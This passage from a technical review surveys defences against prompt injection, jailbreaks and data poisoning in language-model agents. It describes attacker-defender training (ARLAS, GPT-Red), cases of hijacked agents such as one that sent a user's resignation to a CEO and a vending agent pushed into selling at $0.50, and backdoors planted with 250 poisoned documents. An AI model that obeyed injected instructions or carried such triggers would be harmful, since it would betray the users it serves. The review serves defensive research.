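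The paper's introduction also says that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than DPO according to the certificates. The experiments don't establish this. The supervised models chose tools in an ensemble of 500, so the certificate could cover about 250 changes. The DPO models wrote open-ended answers in ensembles of 20, so the certificate could cover at most nine. A fair comparison would use the same task, data and number of models for both methods.

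### Tighter certificates with fewer models

The voting rule assumes that one changed example is enough to control a model's vote, which is usually far too pessimistic. With ten unanimous models, the rule certifies the ensemble against four changed examples. If changing any model's vote provably took at least 30 label flips, an attacker would need at least 150 flips to force a tie, so the ensemble would be safe against 149.

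Mohgaonkar and colleagues certify image classifiers in this way. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, ten models with individual certificates tolerated 26.5% more label flips at the median than 1,000 models with the pessimistic rule. The individual certificates are exact because the networks are infinitely wide and therefore mathematically equivalent to a simpler kind of classifier. Language models have no such certificates, so for now certifying them requires the pessimistic rule and large ensembles.

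### Certified tokens and safe meaning

A stability certificate compares a response with the one the ensemble would have given after training on clean data, but it doesn't assess either response. If a jailbreak works on all 20 models in the ensemble, the harmful answer is certified as stable against changes to nine training examples. Ghitu and Wicker say their method doesn't deal with attacks through prompts.

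A validity certificate rules out only the harmful texts that somebody has listed. An attacker who can't make the model write "mix bleach with ammonia" may still get it to give the same advice in different words. Nobody can list every paraphrase, for the same reason that nobody can list every hostile prompt.

A certificate could cover meaning more directly if a judge assessed each complete response, as in the calculation with noisy embeddings. The proof would then bound how often the judge rejects a response under attack, but any harmful response the judge accepts would count as safe.

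## Do tool-using agents restore the conditions the defences assumed?

In chat, the attacker is usually the user, and it takes a judge to decide whether a response is harmful. Both change when a language model works as an agent, which reads emails and web pages and calls tools (functions that search, send or pay) to carry out a task for its user. The main attack is then prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads. As in control, the agent now has a trusted goal and untrusted observations, and a program can check its actions. But the attacker can still write almost anything, so training against attacks offers no more of a guarantee than it did for chat. Rules on tool calls do offer a guarantee, but only against harms that somebody can specify.

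### An agent as a controller with false readings

Schott and colleagues work with a partially observable MDP, which adds to the ordinary MDP a set of observations and a function $O(x \mid s)$, the probability of observing $x$ when the true state is $s$. For an agent, $s$ includes the mailbox, the bank account and the web pages, and $x$ is the text that a tool returns. The user's request $g$ stays fixed. An attacker who can write to part of the text replaces $x$ with $\nu(x)$, and the agent chooses

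$$a_t \sim \pi\big(\cdot \mid g, \nu(x_1), \dots, \nu(x_t)\big)$$

As in the state-adversarial MDP, a planted instruction to transfer money does nothing unless the agent acts on it by calling the payment tool.

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight, and somebody has added a request for the user's passport number to the search results. The right action is the same with and without that request. The smoothness regulariser and consistency training both rely on this property, which many jailbreaks lack. Training pairs are also easy to build, because the clean search results are available.

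The property fails when the user delegates authority to a document. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) advises users of its browser agent against requests such as reviewing their email and taking whatever action is needed. Under such a request, some instructions in the inbox carry the user's authority, and the agent has to work out which. The property also fails if the attacker changes facts instead of adding instructions, since no policy can recover the real price from a page that shows a false one. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) rules this out in some training tasks by requiring an attacker who replaces an image to preserve the facts needed for the task. This condition serves the same purpose as a small ε did for robots.

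| Classic model | Tool-using agent | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | The user's request | Good, unless the request says to follow a document |
| True state | Mailbox, accounts and pages without the attack | Good for added instructions, poor for false facts |
| Perturbation set | Any text in the places an attacker can write | Limited in place, hardly limited in content |
| Action | A tool call with named arguments | Good; a program can check many arguments |
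| Transition | The tool changes the mailbox or the account | Good, unless the attacker also controls the tool |
| Episode | One task | Poor if the agent keeps a memory between tasks |

Tool-using agents restore the perturbation set less well than the other conditions the defences assumed. In most of Wallace and colleagues' tasks, the attacker may edit one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and the format or length of what it writes is only occasionally limited.

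Memory also makes agents a weaker match for the conditions the defences assumed. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. A defence that treats each task as a separate episode would miss the link between the two sessions.

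### ARLAS and its past attackers

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied attacker-defender training to this setting. Its method, ARLAS, trains two separate models on web tasks from the BrowserGym benchmark. At each step, the attacker reads the page and writes an injection, which the environment inserts at a random line. The agent then reads the page, along with invented private data, and picks a tool call. An episode lasts at most five steps. A string comparison detects whether the call contains any of the private data, so the game needs no judge, but a reworded or encoded leak would go uncounted.

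| Outcome | Agent's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaks private data | −1 | +1 |
| The agent completes the task | +1 | −1 |
| The agent fails or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

The ARLAS paper calls the game zero-sum, but the payoffs in the last row don't sum to zero. This choice is sensible because it gives the attacker no reason merely to disrupt the task, but it means the usual equilibrium guarantee no longer applies. The agent also receives no lower a reward for leaking than for failing the task without a leak, so if no attempt in a GRPO group succeeds, the agent learns nothing about leaking from that group.

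Training the attacker and the agent in turns can make their strategies cycle, as in matching pennies. ARLAS therefore keeps every earlier version of the attacker and picks one at random for each episode of the agent's training, while the attacker trains only against the newest agent. Both models start by imitating successful episodes from larger models, because the base models rarely succeed at either role.

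Here are the results for Gemma 3 12B on unseen tasks. The first two columns use the final ARLAS attacker.

| Agent | Leaks under attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55% | 15% | 38% |
| Trained on tasks only | 48% | 26% | 59% |
| Trained against an attacker that doesn't learn | 39% | 34% | 57% |
| ARLAS without past attackers | 41% | 33% | 55% |
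| ARLAS | 34% | 35% | 56% |

Leaks fell by 21 percentage points, seven of which came from keeping past attackers. The trained agent still leaked in a third of episodes, and the attacker was becoming more successful against it when training stopped. When the agent and attacker came from the same stage of training, the leak rate rose from 24% after five iterations to 31% after ten and 37% after 15.

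An appendix reports a less favourable result for the other model, Qwen3 14B. Against its final attacker, the base model leaked in 12% of episodes and the trained agent in 17%, so the abstract's claim of a significantly lower attack success rate doesn't hold for this model.

ARLAS also gave little protection against unfamiliar attacks. On *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, attack success fell from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen, which would be about six of those cases for Gemma and one for Qwen. Wang and colleagues did not freeze the finished agent and train a new attacker against it, the test that PATROL passed and KataGo failed.

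Two papers from October 2026 develop the idea further. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains web agents inside a model that simulates web pages. Its attacker earns a reward only if the injection makes the agent fail a task it completed in a saved clean run. This is close to the original comparison between a true and a false observation. But another model judges success, and the paper records cases where it accepted results that contradict visible arithmetic. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker construct whole tasks across several types of attack, and reports better robustness with no loss of general ability.

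### Attackers trained by developers

OpenAI has done the same on a far larger scale. It used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against Atlas, its browser agent. The attacker could test each injection in a simulator before committing to it, and the simulator returned the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one published attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the user's resignation to the CEO instead. OpenAI then released a version of the agent trained against these attacks, but published no success rates. It thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

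GPT-Red, the July 2026 successor to ARLAS, trains one attacker against many defenders instead of one agent against many attackers. Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Automatic checks withhold reward from attacks that break the scenario's rules, and defenders earn reward by resisting the attack and finishing the task. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

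OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that in a replica of a public competition, GPT-Red's attacks on the older GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. In the same setting, its average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. Wallace and colleagues also trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and they kept several datasets and the whole area of agentic coding out of its training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out tests. OpenAI says normal capabilities were unaffected.

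These tests hold out scenarios, but most of them keep the same attacker. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, so using GPT-Red to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 will favour GPT-5.6. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes quite different figures from Anthropic. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, and 2.0% against Anthropic's own Opus 5.

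The success rates don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI averages over attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently 1.5% of the time, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 20% of the time. The lack of progress between the two GPT models is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's account. Anthropic is a competitor and may have used different settings, but the obvious explanation is that much of the new robustness is specific to GPT-Red's attacks.

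Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, rewarding its models for recognising and refusing injections in simulated web content. Anthropic reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Opus 4.5 in a browser, and in 1.4% once classifiers and other safeguards were added. For the older Sonnet 4, the same safeguards lowered the rate from 13.8% to 2.0%. The safeguards therefore reduced the success rate more than the change of model did.

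The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is an excellent result, though it is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% for similar attacks. Results also vary a lot with the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the earlier Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, 57.1% succeeded by the 200th attempt.

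### Shields in control

A shield doesn't try to make the policy robust. It starts from a model of the environment and a set $U$ of unsafe states, and works out the largest set $W$ of states from which safety can always be maintained:

$$W = \{\, s \notin U : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } W \,\}$$

While the system runs, the shield lets an action through only if every possible next state is in $W$. Otherwise it substitutes an action that meets this condition. A system that starts in $W$ therefore never reaches $U$, whatever the policy proposes. This guarantee holds even if an attacker has deceived the policy or poisoned its training data.

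$W$ is smaller than the set of states where nothing has gone wrong yet. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres from a wall, it is already outside $W$, so the shield has to brake earlier. The guarantee also requires the shield to have the true distance, so it no longer holds if the shield reads the same falsified sensor as the policy.

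Shields suit agents better than they suit cars in two respects. The shield can read the bank's own records and the user's request, which someone editing a web page can't change. It can also nearly always skip the tool call and ask the user instead, which is safe.

### A rule for a payment

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's electricity bill, up to €150. Before the agent reads anything else, the software around it stores the limit $L = 150$ and a list $P$ that contains only the electricity company's account, taken from the user's saved payees. Let $c$ be the amount already paid during this task. The rule for a payment of amount $a$ to recipient $r$ is

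$$\text{allow } \mathrm{pay}(r, a) \iff r \in P \;\text{ and }\; a > 0 \;\text{ and }\; c + a \le L$$

If the bill is for €92, the rule works as follows:

| Proposed payment | Already paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| €92 to the electricity company | €0 | Allow |
| €92 to an unknown account | €0 | Block and ask the user |
| €92 to the electricity company again | €92 | Block, since the total would be €184 |
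| €140 to the electricity company | €0 | Allow, although it is €48 too much |

The total starts at zero and every allowed payment keeps it at or below €150, so the agent can never pay out more than that, or pay anyone outside $P$, even if an attacker controls every word the model writes. The proof doesn't require a perturbation set or any assumption about the model.

This works only if the software is correct. Every payment has to pass through the check, so the agent must not have another way to pay, such as filling in a form on the bank's website. The software also has to update $c$ before it checks the next call, or two simultaneous payments could both pass.

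The rest depends on the specification. The rule allows the €140 payment because it doesn't specify the amount of the bill. A new supplier is harder to handle because the account number may appear only in an email that an attacker could have written. A rule can't verify that number, so the user has to confirm it. OpenAI designed its agents to ask before making purchases or sending emails, but this works only if the user reads the request carefully.

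GPT-Red's attack on a real vending machine business shows how little protection a loose rule can give. An AI agent ran the machine in OpenAI's office and set its prices. GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price the system allowed. It also got the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The system enforced its price floor, but the floor was too low to help much. A rule against selling below cost would have blocked both prices, but it would also prevent clearance sales.

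### Enforcing rules on language model agents

Several systems from 2025 enforce rules of this kind, but they get the rules from different sources. With AgentSpec, a developer writes each rule in a small language, specifying what triggers it, what it checks and what happens after a violation. ShieldAgent uses language models to extract rules from written policies, which saves work, but an extraction error leaves a gap in the protection.

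CaMeL adds a record of where each value came from. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't call any tools. A rule can then reject an account number because it came from an email, which a check of the number alone couldn't do. But a program written in advance can't easily handle a task whose steps appear only in a document.

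Broad rules are simpler, but they also block more legitimate tasks. Anthropic blocked whole categories of websites, including financial services, when it first tested Claude as a browser agent in August 2025, so a user couldn't have paid the electricity bill through the bank's website. Together with other measures, these blocks reduced the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%.

Lost utility can also depend on whether an attack is under way. *DoomArena* (2025) tested agents built on GPT-4o, a model that is now old, on 114 tasks on a copy of a web forum:

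| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 21.2% | 11.4% |
| Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier | 76.3% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| A second GPT-4o as judge | 0.0% | 18.6% | 0.0% |

Without an attack, the judge's effect on completed tasks is within the margin of error. Under attack, the agent completed no tasks, so an attacker who could no longer hijack it could still stop it from working. The judge is also a language model, so its 0% was measured against particular attacks and isn't guaranteed to hold for others. The payment rule avoids both problems because it blocks one call and lets the agent continue the rest of the task.

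Rules are weakest where a tool argument is free text. A list of approved recipients would have let the resignation letter through, because a user's CEO is an ordinary person to email. A narrower rule that blocked all email for this request would have stopped it, since setting an out-of-office reply doesn't require sending any. Writing such rules for every possible request is a large task, and if a language model writes them, its mistakes become part of the specification.

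Chu points out that permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. An agent may be allowed to read confidential files and to post on a company forum, but it shouldn't post what the files contain. To prevent this, the shield has to track information from one call to the next, as CaMeL does. Corrupted memory is less of a problem for the payment rule, which limits the loss without detecting the attack, as long as the list of payees isn't stored in the corrupted memory.

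## What does the size of language models change?

A limit on an agent's payments works the same way whatever the size of its model. Defences that train, attack or copy the model need more computation for larger models. Size also affects how often attacks succeed, but much less predictably. It barely changes the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs.

### What each defence adds

A forward pass runs an input through a network, and a backward pass computes the gradients. Schott and colleagues measure the compute needed to attack controllers by counting these passes, with a backward pass counted as about two forward passes. Ordinary training needs one of each per example. If an attacker first takes $K$ gradient steps, training needs $K+1$ of each, so a ten-step embedding attack makes training take roughly 11 times as much compute.

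| Defence | Computation for training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with $K$ gradient steps | about $K+1$ times | unchanged |
| Self-RedTeam, one model in both roles | 1.44 to 1.48 times | unchanged |
| Adv-RM, two rounds | 3 times | unchanged |
| Smoothing with $n$ altered copies of the prompt | little change | $n$ times |
| Partitioning the data into $S$ parts | little change | $S$ times |

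Two rounds of Adv-RM triple the GPU-hours used by ordinary RLHF. Bukharin and colleagues report that ordinary RLHF took 32 GPU-hours to train the reward model and 192 to train the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 GPU-hours to train an attacker and 32 to train a new reward model.

Partitioning hardly changes the total computation needed for training because each of the $S$ models sees only $1/S$ of the data. But a developer trains the models once and has to run all of them for every answer. Ghitu and Wicker reduced the delay in answering by fine-tuning only part of each model, which also weakened the guarantees. If 20 copies share the first 90% of their layers, those layers run only once, and each token takes the equivalent of $0.9 + 20 \times 0.1 = 2.9$ passes instead of 20.

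### A controller and a 7-billion-parameter model

These multipliers also apply to controllers, but they rarely matter there. For example, a Half Cheetah controller with two hidden layers of 64 units, a common size for such tasks, has 17 inputs, six outputs and only 5,702 parameters.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, use the standard estimate that a forward pass takes two operations per parameter for each token. The same estimate works for a controller, with an observation in place of a token. Their strongest training attack runs GCG for 64 steps and tries 128 candidates at each step. Each step therefore takes one forward pass, one backward pass and 128 more forward passes, which is equivalent to 131 forward passes if the backward pass counts as two.

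| | Half Cheetah controller | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5,702 | 7 billion |
| Operations per forward pass | 11,404 | $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ per token |
| Attack during training | 10 gradient steps | 64 GCG steps |
| Forward passes per attack | 30 | 8,384 |
| Operations per attack | $3.4 \times 10^5$ | $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ for 120 tokens |

The attack on the language model takes about 40 billion times as many operations as the attack on the controller. The parameters account for a factor of 1.2 million, the number of tokens for 120, and the token search for 280. A million attacks on the controller would take about as much computation as processing 24 tokens with the language model. If the attacker changes only the end of the prompt, storing intermediate results for the unchanged beginning can cut the work by a factor of about four, which makes little difference to the comparison.

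### Shortcuts

Attacking embeddings removes the factor of 280, because ten gradient steps again take only 30 forward passes. The other two factors remain.

A learned attacker needs even less computation per attack. Schott and colleagues point out that learned attackers of controllers take a lot of training but then need only one forward pass per perturbation. A 7-billion-parameter attacker that reads a 100-token request and writes a 100-token prompt uses about $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ operations, 5,000 times fewer than the GCG attack. Attacker-defender training is therefore more attractive for language models than the size of a second model suggests. The initial training can still take a lot of computation, as it did for GPT-Red, but the developer can reuse the attacker.

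Memory is a separate problem. Full training with Adam, the usual optimiser, takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for 7 billion parameters. That is more than the 80 GB on the graphics processors that Bukharin and colleagues used, and two separate models need twice as much. A low-rank adapter reduces the memory needed by freezing each large weight matrix and training only two thin matrices, whose product it adds to the large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. However, adapters do little to speed up an attack, because every pass still runs through the whole model.

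Liu and colleagues write that earlier work with several language models made compromises such as adapters, lower numerical precision and offline updates. Self-RedTeam trains all parameters but saves memory by using one model for both roles.

SignCert-PO considers changes only to the last layer of the reward model. With 4,096 features, that layer has 4,097 parameters, fewer than the Half Cheetah controller has. An exact formula is possible at that size, but the formula leaves out nearly all of the network.

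### Are larger models harder to attack?

Howe and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers from two model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The tasks included spotting spam, classifying film reviews and choosing the more harmless of two conversations, which is close to what a reward model does.

Without adversarial training, larger size made models harder to attack on only some tasks. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when models had to say which of two words is longer. For Qwen2.5, the benefit of size was even less consistent.

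The pattern was clearer in models that had already been through safety training. When Howe and colleagues tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful requests, each model resisted the GCG attack better than the next smaller one. They attribute this to safety training, from which larger models seem to learn more per example.

Reward models don't follow that pattern. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three Skywork reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Inserting sentences worked better as an attack on the larger models, but the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust. The 8-billion-parameter model is the one that scored gibberish above GPT-5's answers.

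*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) argues the opposite, with a theorem and tests on 21 pretrained models. It studies how well models learn a task from examples in their prompt (in-context learning) when an attacker tampers with that prompt. Robustness generally grew with capacity, although a 3-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed one with 7 billion in one test. Models with less than 70% accuracy on clean prompts had almost no robustness, so part of the trend may come from small models that couldn't do the task even without an attack. Howe and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only examples that a model got right before the attack.

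*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that larger Qwen2.5 models took more computation to attack, without an equivalent gain in robustness. Some of the extra computation comes from running a larger network on every query. In *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (2025), larger attacker models drew more harmful output from smaller targets, so a model that resists today's attackers may do worse against larger ones.

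### Larger models gain more from adversarial training

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples and trained on a mixture of 1,000 attacked and clean ones. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further training brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took enough extra computation that the total was higher.

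Greater size also extended the protection to attacks similar to those used in training, but not to less similar ones. The training attacks added tokens at the end of the text. When the attacker inserted them 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones had gained little from the training. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably robust.

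Results for two defences that use reinforcement learning point in the same direction. Sel and colleagues report these attack success rates for planted text in Llama 3 models:

| Method | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 77% | 81% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Circuit Breakers | 13% | 16% | 18% |
| Backtracking with reinforcement learning | 7% | 5% | 3% |

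The original models became easier to attack as they grew, and so did those with Circuit Breakers. With backtracking, larger models were harder to attack, though the differences are small. Self-play in Self-RedTeam also helped larger models more. It lowered the success rate of disguised harmful requests by 38% for Qwen2.5 3B, 43% for the 7B model and 50% for the 14B model, relative to each model's initial rate. Three sizes from one family are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the results for classifiers.

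### When both sides spend more

For the attacker, more computation helps steadily. Howe and colleagues fit the success rate $p$ with

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 10^b \kappa^a$$

where $\kappa$ is the computation spent on the attack. If $a = 1$, for example, doubling the computation raises a success rate of 2% to 3.9%.

They then measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. On logarithmic scales, the slope of attacker compute against defender compute was below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would only force the attacker to use twice as much. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

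However, larger models shifted the whole curve in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that with sufficiently large models, attacking could eventually take more computation than defending. That is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 11.6 billion parameters. It could be too pessimistic about defence, because they used GCG for adversarial training, and embedding attacks take less computation. It could also be too optimistic, because their attacker starts from scratch on each example, while a real one may find a jailbreak that works on many requests.

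### Larger networks in control

In control tasks, larger networks are clearly harder to verify. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of policies for a grid game and for robot navigation, and used formal verification to estimate what share of possible inputs leads to an unsafe action. They note that even small networks can be hard to verify.

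Their method also depends on having few inputs. It splits the input space into boxes and checks each one, splitting again where the answer is unclear. Splitting each of Half Cheetah's 17 input ranges in half gives 131,072 boxes. Doing the same for a 100-token prompt with 4,096 embedding values per token would give $2^{409{,}600}$ boxes.

There is less evidence about robustness itself. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that reducing the capacity of a network's deep layers can make it more robust, but it studies image classification, not control.

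### 250 poisoned documents

Larger models train on more data, which might dilute an attacker's contribution. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor they planted made a model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

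The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the poisoned share of tokens fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016% without weakening the attack.

Fine-tuning gave the same result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

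Defenders who measure the attacker's task as a percentage of the training data will therefore overestimate it. Earlier work assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the pretraining data, which would be 260 million tokens for the largest model. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, roughly 600 times fewer.

A proof that covers a small share of poisoned data may also offer little protection against a trigger. The bound for trimmed DPO has the curvature of the loss in its denominator. Clean data without the trigger add almost no curvature in the direction that the trigger affects, so the bound can stay large there.

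Defences that count examples suit this threat better, but current ones are small. To certify a token against 250 added documents, Ghitu and Wicker's method needs a lead of 501 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. Protection in practice could be much better than this guarantee. If each of 20 models needed about 250 poisoned examples of its own, an attacker would need at least 2,750 to control a majority. This estimate applies a result about whole training sets to parts of one, so it needs testing.

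None of these experiments involved RLHF. Rando and Tramèr had planted backdoors through human comparisons, but Souly and colleagues note that such studies didn't examine how the attack's success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data. A constant number of poisoned comparisons could plausibly suffice for DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons much as supervised fine-tuning trains on examples. With a separate reward model, the comparisons affect the policy only indirectly, and the policy may learn the backdoor only if the trigger also appears in the prompts used for reinforcement learning.

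It is also unclear whether a backdoor from pretraining survives later safety training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. They describe earlier evidence as inconclusive, including one study in which backdoors persisted through DPO and another in which larger models were more likely to keep them.

### The largest models tested

The table gives the largest model of known size on which researchers tested each defence.

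| Defence | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|
| Trimming and penalties for poisoned comparisons | No language model trained |
| SignCert-PO | 3 billion |
| Partition certificates for preference data | 4 billion |
| R2D2 | 7 billion |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | 7 billion |
| Corrections for verifier errors | 7 billion |
| Latent adversarial training | 8 billion |
| AdvGame | 8 billion |
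| Adv-RM | 8 billion |
| Backtracking with reinforcement learning | 9 billion |
| Self-RedTeam | 14 billion |
| ARLAS | 14 billion |
| Consistency training | 27 billion |

Attacks have been tested on much larger models than defences have. Adv-RM's attacker fooled a reward model with 340 billion parameters, but Bukharin and colleagues trained robust reward models with only 8 billion. Llama 405B, an open model they used as a judge, is 15 times as large as the largest model in the table and about 50 times as large as a typical one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models.

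Some of these methods can be run on commercial models. Consistency training was used on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and training against GPT-Red was used on GPT-5.6. But comparing successive commercial models, such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because other parts of the training may also have changed.
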